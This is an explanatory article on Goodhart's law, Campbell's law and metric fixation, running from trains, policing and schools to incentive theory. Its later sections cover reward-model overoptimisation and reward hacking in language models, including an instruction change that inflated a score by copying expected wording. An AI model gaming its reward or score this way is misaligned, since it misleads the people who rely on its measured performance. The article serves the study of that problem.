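# Metric fixation and Goodhart's law: why single performance measures mislead in systems of people and machines

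## Goals, measures and targets

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the thing it stands for once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was talking about the money supply. Writers in other fields have since applied the idea to exam marks, crime figures and hospital waiting times, and computer scientists apply it to programs that learn by raising a score. Metric fixation is a newer term for the habit of trusting standardised numbers, and the rewards attached to them, over the judgement of experienced people. This habit often leads to the failure that Goodhart's law describes.

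Suburban trains in Melbourne give a small example. The operator, Metro Trains, had to run at least 98 per cent of its scheduled trains and get more than 88 per cent of them in on time, according to Star Weekly's *Sydenham line*. A late train can make up minutes by skipping stops. In the Australian Greens' *Station Skipping*, a politician complained that the contract penalised cancellations only when a train started or finished short of its route or left out the city loop. A train that skipped only suburban stations escaped that penalty and helped the on-time figure, while the people on the platform waited for the next one. Metro told Bayside News that it did this only to recover from a major disruption or prevent a major delay, and that it had altered 60 of 19,127 services on one line in three months. Across the network, the practice affected 97 of more than 60,000 trains in a month, according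 to the Premier of Victoria's *Labor Government Moves To Curb Station Skipping* (2015). The harm was small, but skipping stations raised the percentage of punctual trains by making some passengers get home later.

The goal in this case is that passengers reach their stations on time. A goal is whatever an organisation or designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Researchers working out how to measure a goal call it a construct. A measure, or metric, is a number people use to judge how far they have met the goal, such as the share of trains that arrive on time. That share is also a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal nobody observes directly, because the operator logs when trains arrive but not when each passenger does. A measure becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties or training to it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people, or an algorithm, push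 to raise the measure. It grows with the size of the penalty, and perhaps with each failure. Star Weekly reported speculation that the bypasses happened because Metro had just missed two monthly targets.

A railway can improve its punctuality figures by cancelling late trains, if the rules leave cancelled trains out of the count. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* accused the state railway, Deutsche Bahn, of doing this in 2025. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* summarises one of the magazine's examples, an express from Munich to Hamburg. The company cancelled the train, citing staff shortages, but employees said that it ran to Hamburg empty. Deutsche Bahn replied that it sometimes cancels a train early when that makes operational sense and passengers have other connections. It also denied embellishing its data, in a statement to NPR (*Germany's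 train service is one of Europe's worst*, 2025). The dispute remains open, but the company was under pressure because the share of its long-distance trains arriving on time had fallen from 78.5 per cent in 2017 to 62.5 per cent in 2024.

### Campbell, Goodhart and the slogan

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arguably reached the idea before Goodhart. Historians of the idea trace versions of it to 1969, when Campbell remarked in *Reforms as experiments* that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to those whose outcomes they can control. He gave the full statement in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which he had presented in an earlier version in Hungary in May 1974.

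In the text reprinted as Campbell (2011), Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. He described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". His closest approach to a controlled comparison was between votes and census returns in Chicago. Voting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided almost nothing.

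Donald Campbell's passage on school tests is the one that educators quote. Achievement tests may well be good indicators of general achievement, he wrote, "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching. He cited a scandal in Texarkana, in the United States, where schools had hired outside contractors to give extra lessons and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test.

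Goodhart drew his observation from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money growth to help control inflation. Economists have several measures of money, called aggregates, which differ in the kinds of deposit they include. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes (total earnings before any correction for inflation). One Bank of England study described its equations as "a useful guide for monetary policy"; a later one, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, re-examined those findings in light of newer experience. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In his recollections, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of this. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns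 seemed most extreme in the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart therefore proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke, based on only limited observation, and he again called it a throwaway line in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. Some support came later from a comparison of several developed economies, cited in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from Australia's central bank. In each country, the targeted monetary aggregate behaved differently from the others. The untargeted aggregates serve as a rough control group because they went through the same oil shock.

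Goodhart's statement and Campbell's make different claims, though they are often treated as the same law. Goodhart described a failure of inference, in which a regularity that a policymaker relied on stops holding and can no longer be used to forecast or influence outcomes. His statement doesn't imply that the economy itself gets worse, though he added that authorities who have announced a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. Campbell's second law concerns damage to the activity being measured. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) makes a similar distinction between Goodhart, an economist who noticed a structural breakdown when rules change, and Campbell, a social scientist who watched people exploit the rules.

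Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, show both kinds of damage. Campbell took the case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. When officers fail to record complaints, or put off recording them until they have solved the crime, the rate becomes a worse guide to police work, which is Goodhart's point. Skolnick also found burglars who had won lighter sentences by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the rate. He believed that many of the confessions were false. Rewarding confessions for the sake of the rate damaged the administration of justice, and correcting the statistics afterwards would not repair that damage.

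The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article adapted from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, on the growing national scrutiny of British universities (Strathern, 1997). She reworded it from *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996), which first put the law in terms of measures and targets: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern was writing about examinations. In her next sentence, which people usually leave out, she added that the more examiners and candidates come to expect a given performance, the worse the examination separates one candidate from another (quoted in Unintended Consequences, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*).

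The slogan is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence but cruder. Goodhart said "tend to" and spoke of pressure, which comes in degrees, whereas the slogan implies that setting any target immediately ruins the measure. A commentator argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart could hardly have been attacking targets in general, since he worked for a central bank.

### Metric fixation and the McNamara fallacy

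The historian Jerry Muller named the wider habit "metric fixation" in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He defines it as keeping three beliefs even after acting on them has gone wrong. The first is that an organisation can and should replace judgement, acquired through experience and talent, with standardised numerical comparisons. The second is that publishing those numbers makes institutions accountable. The third is that the best way to motivate staff is to tie pay or reputation to the numbers. Muller says explicitly that he objects only to excessive measurement and to measuring the wrong things.

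Muller's case studies from schools, medicine, policing, the armed forces and business are good evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of institution. They can't show how often targets fail, because he collected cases of failure. Manheim agrees that higher education suffers from the tyranny Muller describes, but he also credits metrics with real improvements in business, medicine and education, and argues that designers can often avoid the harm. His remedies include keeping the exact measure secret and choosing it only after the work is done, both of which sacrifice some fairness and trust.

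Campbell had little faith in the judgement that numbers would replace. He complained that officials who refused to allot places on a social programme by lottery preferred "incompetent and partisan judgment". If that is the alternative, a flawed number may still be the better guide. Muller's case is strongest where the people whose judgement is replaced are good at the job.

The McNamara fallacy is a related idea that predates Goodhart's law. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich coined the term in a 1971 speech to marketing executives and named it after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War. In Yankelovich's description, a manager first measures whatever is easy to measure, then disregards the rest or gives it an arbitrary value, then presumes that the rest is unimportant, and finally denies that it exists. In one story from 1962, an Air Force officer told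 McNamara that his list of indicators for the war left out the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara reportedly pencilled the item in, then erased it because he could not measure it.

This error needs no reward and no cheating, so it can occur where Goodhart's law does not apply. The error and the effect Goodhart's law describes occurred together in Vietnam. Campbell recounts that the army introduced the "body count", a tally of enemy dead left on the battlefield, as an honest reform, because earlier casualty estimates had been unverifiable and unbelievably large. Then commanders began to judge individual units by it, and having bodies to count became a military goal that competed with holding territory. Campbell even attributes Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to this pressure, but he cites no evidence for that claim.

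### People and machines in one system

The same terms apply to machines. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Training by reward means scoring a model's outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so the score is literally a target. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems.

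A single number leaves out more when people and programs work together. Suppose a company gives its customer-support staff a language model that drafts replies, and judges the arrangement by the share of drafts that staff send unchanged. The company wants correct answers, quick answers, and staff who can still handle unusual cases on their own. Manheim points out that when goals conflict, there may be no measure that even correlates with all of them. His example is education, where people want graduates who are employable, curious, informed as citizens and satisfied with their lives, but end up recording grade averages.

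The staff and the software also adapt to each other. Staff learn which drafts they can trust, and the developer trains the next version on the drafts that staff accepted. The share of unchanged drafts will rise if the drafts get better or if staff stop reading them, and the company can't tell which from the number alone. Some effects also appear late. If employees gradually lose the ability to answer without help, nobody will notice until the program fails or gets a question unlike any before. In Manheim's general form of the problem, the outcome that matters falls outside the period anyone can measure, and its relation to whatever people can record in the meantime is unknown.

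### How a measure parts from its goal

One way a proxy can mislead is that whoever picks the highest score picks luck along with merit, because every proxy contains some error. Central banks that chose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record were partly choosing a lucky record, and could expect the aggregate to be somewhat less steady afterwards even if nobody changed their behaviour. Luck alone would only have brought the chosen aggregate back towards the average. But Goodhart thought the targeted aggregates did worse than the rest, which would require some further cause. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the possible causes into four formal variants of the law.

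People can also neglect work that isn't measured without being dishonest. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When staff were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Similarly, a Soviet nail factory with a target for weight made the largest nails, and one with a target for the number of items made the smallest.

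Gaming means improving a measure in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. In the 1990s the US Passport Office set a limit on how long anyone should stand in line, and its field offices reported that they had met it. *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2019) reports that a colleague of the author then visited the New York office and was turned away at the door for not having an appointment. This is one person's anecdote, but much fuller records exist for English hospitals under waiting-time targets.

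The last route is psychological, when people come to treat the measure as if it were the goal. Psychologists and accounting researchers call this surrogation. It can be hard to tell whether someone has really confused the two or is making an excuse. After the evaluator caught them, the Texarkana contractors argued that they had done nothing wrong, because the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test.

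## What happens to the goal as a proxy is optimised harder

Luck, neglect, gaming and surrogation all separate a measure from its goal, but they do different amounts of damage as people push the measure higher. Some only make a high score less impressive than it looks, while others reverse progress towards the goal as the score keeps rising. A cautious trial of the target may not reveal this reversal. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law differ in how the link between measure and goal breaks.

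### Four ways the link breaks

In the regressional variant, whoever selects for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the tall team will probably beat a team picked at random. But height is only part of ability, and a coach who judges ability by height alone will be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this variant.

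In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, height above the ground is a usable proxy for wind speed at low altitude. The relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so someone who kept climbing to find stronger wind would eventually be misled. A similar failure occurs when the relationship is curved but people have fitted a straight line to the short stretch they have seen.

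The causal variant arises when someone changes the world instead of choosing among existing options. A planner may know exactly how wind speed varies across a region and put many windmills where it is highest. The windmills then alter the wind, so the planner's records, though accurate when they were made, no longer describe the site.

The adversarial variant involves other people, or programs, with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story from colonial India, with some doubt about its truth, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before. Staff who game a target are another example.

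According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation pressure grows: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A measure that works well in a small trial may therefore fail under full optimisation pressure, and an adversary has a reason to wait until the trial is over before exploiting it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law described. The second objection fits Goodhart's own account of the monetary aggregates, whose behaviour luck alone would not explain. But the regressional variant can be calculated exactly, which gives a baseline for judging the other variants.

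### Selecting luck along with merit

Suppose a firm hires by test score. Let G be a candidate's real ability, E the error in the test on the day, and M = G + E the score. Assume ability and error are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and that each has a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The variance of a quantity, written var, measures its spread as the average squared distance from its mean.

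The firm sees a score of m and wants the expected value of G. Try a prediction of the form k × m, and choose k so that the leftover, G − kM, has no correlation with the score. That requires k to equal the covariance of G and M (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of M. Because G and E are independent, the covariance of G and M is just var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(E). For normal variables, zero correlation also means independence, so the score carries no information about the leftover, whose average stays at zero. The prediction is therefore exact on average:

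expected G, given M = m, is m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E))

If ability and error both have a variance of 1, a candidate who scores 3 has an expected ability of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, because each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error variance is 3, the same score implies an expected ability of only 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

Either way the firm gets less ability than the score indicates, but each extra point on the test adds a fixed amount of expected ability, half a point in one case and a quarter of a point in the other. The highest scorer is still the best choice, and a firm that knows the two variances can predict ability correctly on average by shrinking every score by the right fraction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a version of the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that the goal would always rise with the proxy if this were the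 only problem.

The shape of the error matters, though. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which the goal's value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the measure adds or subtracts exactly 10 with equal probability. A measured value of 8 almost certainly means that the true value is −2, since the alternative, 18, is practically impossible under that distribution. Likewise, a measured value of −8 almost certainly means that the true value is 2, so the option that looks much worse is better. A correction that uses the known shape of the error removes nearly all the noise. In practice, the correction is often too hard to compute, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions about the error.

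### When very large errors are common

Large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. An error is about 700 times less likely to exceed four standard deviations (the square root of the variance) than to exceed two, and about 50 billion times less likely to exceed eight than four. Under a power law, each time the threshold doubles, the probability of exceeding it is divided by the same factor, perhaps six. Mathematicians call distributions like the power law heavy-tailed and distributions like the bell curve light-tailed.

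When a measure's errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually requires both a good candidate and a good deal of luck. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, a single extreme error is the more likely explanation, and the candidate's merit hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how the error distribution affects the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates as that group is made smaller and smaller. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

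They first assume that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly and the average goal keeps rising. They then suppose that the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker than a normal distribution's but thinner than a power law's, the average goal rises and then levels off permanently. If the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, drops sharply and returns to one half, the average from picking options at random.

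The drop occurs because, under a power law, the larger an error must be to exceed a threshold, the further it can be expected to overshoot. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to exceed a high threshold, so when it does, it tends to exceed it by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options. The result reverses when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because a few options are then so much better than the rest that they dominate the top of the ranking, and the correlation climbs towards one as selection tightens.

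When a proxy's error is independent of the goal, it can remove all the benefit of optimisation, but selecting every option that scores above a threshold cannot give a worse average than choosing at random. This is because a better option needs less favourable error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The average can be worse than random only if the error depends on the goal, with the largest overestimates going to the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the average goal falls without limit as the threshold rises. The error in their example has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking only those two properties would not reveal the problem.

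Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and study two cases. Their definitions also differ from the 2024 ones. In a "benign" case, the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. In a "weak" case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in a "strong" case, it falls to its minimum. The power-law case with a goal between 0 and 1, which was strong under the 2024 definition, is only weak under this one.

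When goal and error are both normal, they find the benign result whatever the dependence between the two, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, the result can fail. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 3 and a covariance of −1.5, the derivation above gives an expected goal of −1.5 for a score of 3. But such a measure would be negatively correlated with the goal across the whole pool, and anyone who compared the two on ordinary data would reject it. With bell curves the slope is the same everywhere, so the relationship seen at moderate scores also holds at extreme ones.

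That reassurance does not hold when the error is heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal is a positive number averaging 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The typical error can be tiny, so that the measure looks excellent across the pool, but the average goal among the options above the bar still falls towards zero, its lower limit, as the bar rises. A larger exponent in the power law means a lighter tail, but it makes the average goal fall faster. When the exponent is 4, a tenfold higher bar divides the average goal by about 1,000, and when it is 5, by about 10,000. When the error is independent of the goal, a lighter tail does less harm instead. This is one constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open what happens when the goal itself is heavy-tailed and the error depends on it.

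The theorems assume that the measure is the goal plus an error, that there is only one measure, and that nobody games it. Most of the results also concern the limit as selection becomes infinitely strict. Real selection never gets that strict, and it's less clear how soon the harm begins. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. Under this rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can safely be used to select only about the top half of the options, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their calculations show that the rule can be far too strict. In an example where the goal was also heavy-tailed, the rule implied that danger began at about the top 1 in 256, but the strong effect appeared only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

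They also simulated a recommendation program whose users gradually come to prefer what it shows them. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the goal reached 56,539 units of user satisfaction, while the version that did best on the measure reached 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this toy model is not compelling evidence about real platforms. But it does show that people adapting to a product can cause errors that depend on the goal.

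### Experiments on trained systems

In most real institutions, nobody can observe the true goal while optimising a proxy, so researchers have built artificial settings in which they know both. One line of work uses reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a program that takes a series of actions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used small simulated worlds, including grids with an exit to find and a grid with a cliff to avoid. In each world they drew two reward functions at random and called one the true reward. They made proxies by blending increasing amounts of the other function into the true reward, then trained programs on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure and scored the results by the true reward.

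In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which gave 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and later fell. The rest showed no such drop, which means an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee a decline. The percentage depends on how the researchers built their worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often targets fail elsewhere.

Their explanation is geometric and does not depend on luck or heavy tails. It treats every behaviour open to the program as a point in a many-sided solid, and the true reward and the proxy as directions in that space. A program improves on either one by moving in its direction. If the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, so the early stages of training help. When the program reaches a face of the solid, it can no longer move straight ahead, so it moves along the face in whatever direction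 still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. At each new face the direction changes again, and the true reward may start to fall. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the smaller this risk.

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for checking and used the rest to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the answers.

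They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They tracked how far the answers had moved from those of the original model with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure that is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

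best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the gold score starts at zero. In the best-of-n formula, the α term dominates at first, so the gold score rises. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence, while the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000.

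"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two constants to variants of Goodhart's law. It attributes the α term to the regressional variant, in which some of the proxy's gain is noise, and most of the β term, which causes the decline, to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers are better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will favour length, and optimisation will produce answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Larger proxy models had smaller β and higher peaks. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance.

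The set-up measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but left out an important source of error, the gap between what human labellers choose and what they actually want. Both gaps affect chatbots trained on user approval. Gao and colleagues also thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems.

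Later work agrees that over-optimisation is common but disagrees about how regular it is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and treats divergence from the goal as a systematic result of optimising any compressed proxy. The evidence does not support such a general claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the one it scores highest never does harm. The paper also summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among a finished model's answers. Depending on the conditions, they found steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed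 by improvement.

The same article describes a case in which optimisation changed only the instructions given to a model. One change raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the output copied the expected wording. The model's precision at identifying defects, the actual task, did not improve, so performance on the goal did not rise and then fall.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

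If the goal rises before it falls, an obvious response is to stop optimising before the fall, and Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule. The designer sets an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops as soon as any true reward within that angle could start to fall. In their experiments the rule prevented the drop every time, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It loses reward because it guards against the worst case even when the actual true reward would have kept rising. Most of their experiments had no drop to prevent, so stopping early in those could only lose reward. The rule suits cases where a decline would be disastrous, but it depends on the bound being right. If the proxy is further from the goal than the designer believed, the rule can fail to protect against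 the drop at all.

Developers of language models more often limit how far the trained model departs from the original, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training ended at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

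A limit on divergence can also fail outright if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A model altered to give such answers one time in a hundred adds about 10 to its average score, yet its divergence from the original is less than 0.1. (Best-of-n with 60,000 answers has a divergence of about 10.) If even rarer answers earn even higher scores, the model can get the same gain with even less divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, heavy-tailed errors allow models with an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no divergence, and no more real usefulness than the model they started from. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty lets the goal rise as far as one likes.

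Kwa and colleagues then checked two publicly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring answers also found nothing dangerous. Using the highest-scoring answer 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and they doubt that the errors in real reward models are independent of the goal. They conclude that the divergence penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. Capping the reward is one remedy for heavy tails, but it also hides any real difference between answers that score above the cap.

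How much divergence to allow depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of the permitted divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They also prove, in a simplified model, that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They advise letting the divergence limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit wastes what the proxy has learned and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

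Extra safety therefore requires much more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which justifies about twice the divergence and multiplies the gain by about 1.4. Gao and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons in stages during training, so that each new proxy learns from the answers the model has begun to give. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, this offsets part of the β term and leaves the α term unchanged. They derived this result from assumptions and did not test it.

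Another approach is to optimise less hard when choosing. A quantiliser, which *Embedded Agency* credits to Taylor (2015), starts from a set of options that people trust on average, keeps the top fraction by the measure, and picks one of those at random. If the average error over the trusted set is at most 0.1, the measure overestimates the goal by at most 1 on average for a random pick from the top 10 per cent, and by at most 10 for a pick from the top 1 per cent. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which options carry the errors. But someone has to supply the trusted set and the bound on its error, and people will be tempted to keep shrinking the fraction, because each reduction seems to improve performance until, perhaps suddenly, further reductions stop helping.

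## Why people pursue the measure and neglect the rest

The results on luck and heavy tails take the gap between a measure and its goal as given. In a workplace, employees create much of that gap by how they divide their time, and they can do so honestly. If a school judges a teacher on arithmetic scores, she may drop a class debate to make room for more arithmetic. After some years, she may also come to believe that good teaching means high arithmetic scores. Economists have mostly studied how measures divert effort, while accounting researchers and philosophers have studied how they change people's beliefs.

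### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of diverted effort in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted people for research. An insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged their accuracy by counting letters of complaint and returned cheques. Customers complained loudly when they were underpaid but seldom when they were overpaid, so clerks told new colleagues, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blamed managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their habit of rewarding whatever behaviour was easiest to see. His examples show that rewards can backfire, but he had no theory of when they will.

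In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier economic models could not explain this. They treated a job as a single task, and the main reason they gave for not paying by results was that workers dislike an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one of them also draws attention away from the others.

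In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one worker puts effort a into work that the employer can measure and effort b into work that nobody can measure. The employer sees x = a + e, where e is random error that averages zero, and pays a fixed sum F plus a bonus of p for each unit of x. The burden on the worker, C(a + b), depends only on the total, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. They also assume that people don't mind working up to some total T, after which more hours become a burden. A worker on a flat wage will put in T hours and, having no preference about how to divide them, will divide them as the employer asks.

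With a bonus, the worker's expected benefit, apart from any dislike of risk, is:

F + p × a − C(a + b)

Suppose the worker moves one hour from b to a. Total hours stay the same, so the work is no harder, but expected pay rises by p. The same is true of every further hour moved, so any bonus, however small, drives b to zero. If the job is worthless to the employer without some of the unmeasured work, the bonus destroys all of its value, and a flat wage is better. This holds even for a worker who does not mind risk. A more accurate measure of a would not help, because the employer would still have no measure of b.

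Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling. Contracts for such work rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, and the two economists think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner who paid for speed would get it at the expense of care and helpful advice.

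The extreme result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best bonus when the worker does some of each task, which in simplified notation is:

p = (A − kB) / (1 + R)

Here A is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B is the value of a little more unmeasured work. k is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. R is zero when the measure is exact or the worker does not mind risk, and grows with the error in the measure. Suppose A and B are both 10 and the measure is exact. If the tasks do not compete, k is 0 and the best bonus is 10. If each extra hour of measured work displaces 0.8 hours of unmeasured work, the best bonus falls to 2. But k can also be negative, when doing one task makes the other easier. If each extra hour of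 measured work brings an extra half hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 15. A teacher whose pupils learn to read fluently may find it easier to teach them history, and in that case a reward for reading scores also helps them learn history.

An invented example shows how much value can be lost when effort shifts to measured work. Suppose the value of a job is √(a·b), where a is the hours spent on measured work and b the hours spent on unmeasured work, and a worker has ten hours to divide between them. Spending 5 hours on each produces a value of 5. If a bonus leads the worker to spend 9 hours on measured work and 1 on the rest, measured output rises by 80 per cent while value falls to 3. With only 1 hour of unmeasured work, the worker would need 25 hours of measured work to get back to a value of 5. A smaller shift, from 5 hours of measured work to 6, raises measured output by 20 per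 cent and lowers value by only about 2 per cent. A worker who began with 1 hour of measured work and 9 of unmeasured work would produce more value by shifting some time to measured work.

Besides weakening the bonus, employers can divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. In a school, one teacher might drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary teaches reasoning. That only works where the tasks can be separated, and a teacher who explains fractions well is usually teaching both.

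As evidence for the model, they point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which then owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the theory, a manager on commission would chase this month's sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a franchisee would bear that loss personally. The pattern is only modest support for the theory, which was partly built to explain patterns like it.

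Direct experiments on pay have given mixed results. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that workers paid by the piece sometimes produced both more and better work than workers on a fixed wage. The researchers suggest that workers who didn't know how closely they were watched saw piece rates as a sign that the employer was good at checking quality, so they took more care. If so, the effect should fade once workers learn that nobody checks.

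### School tests with consequences

Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced their model with the dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores, and schools have since provided much of the evidence. The largest attempt to attach consequences to scores began in 2002 with No Child Left Behind, a federal law. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics, and penalised schools where too few pupils reached a standard called proficiency.

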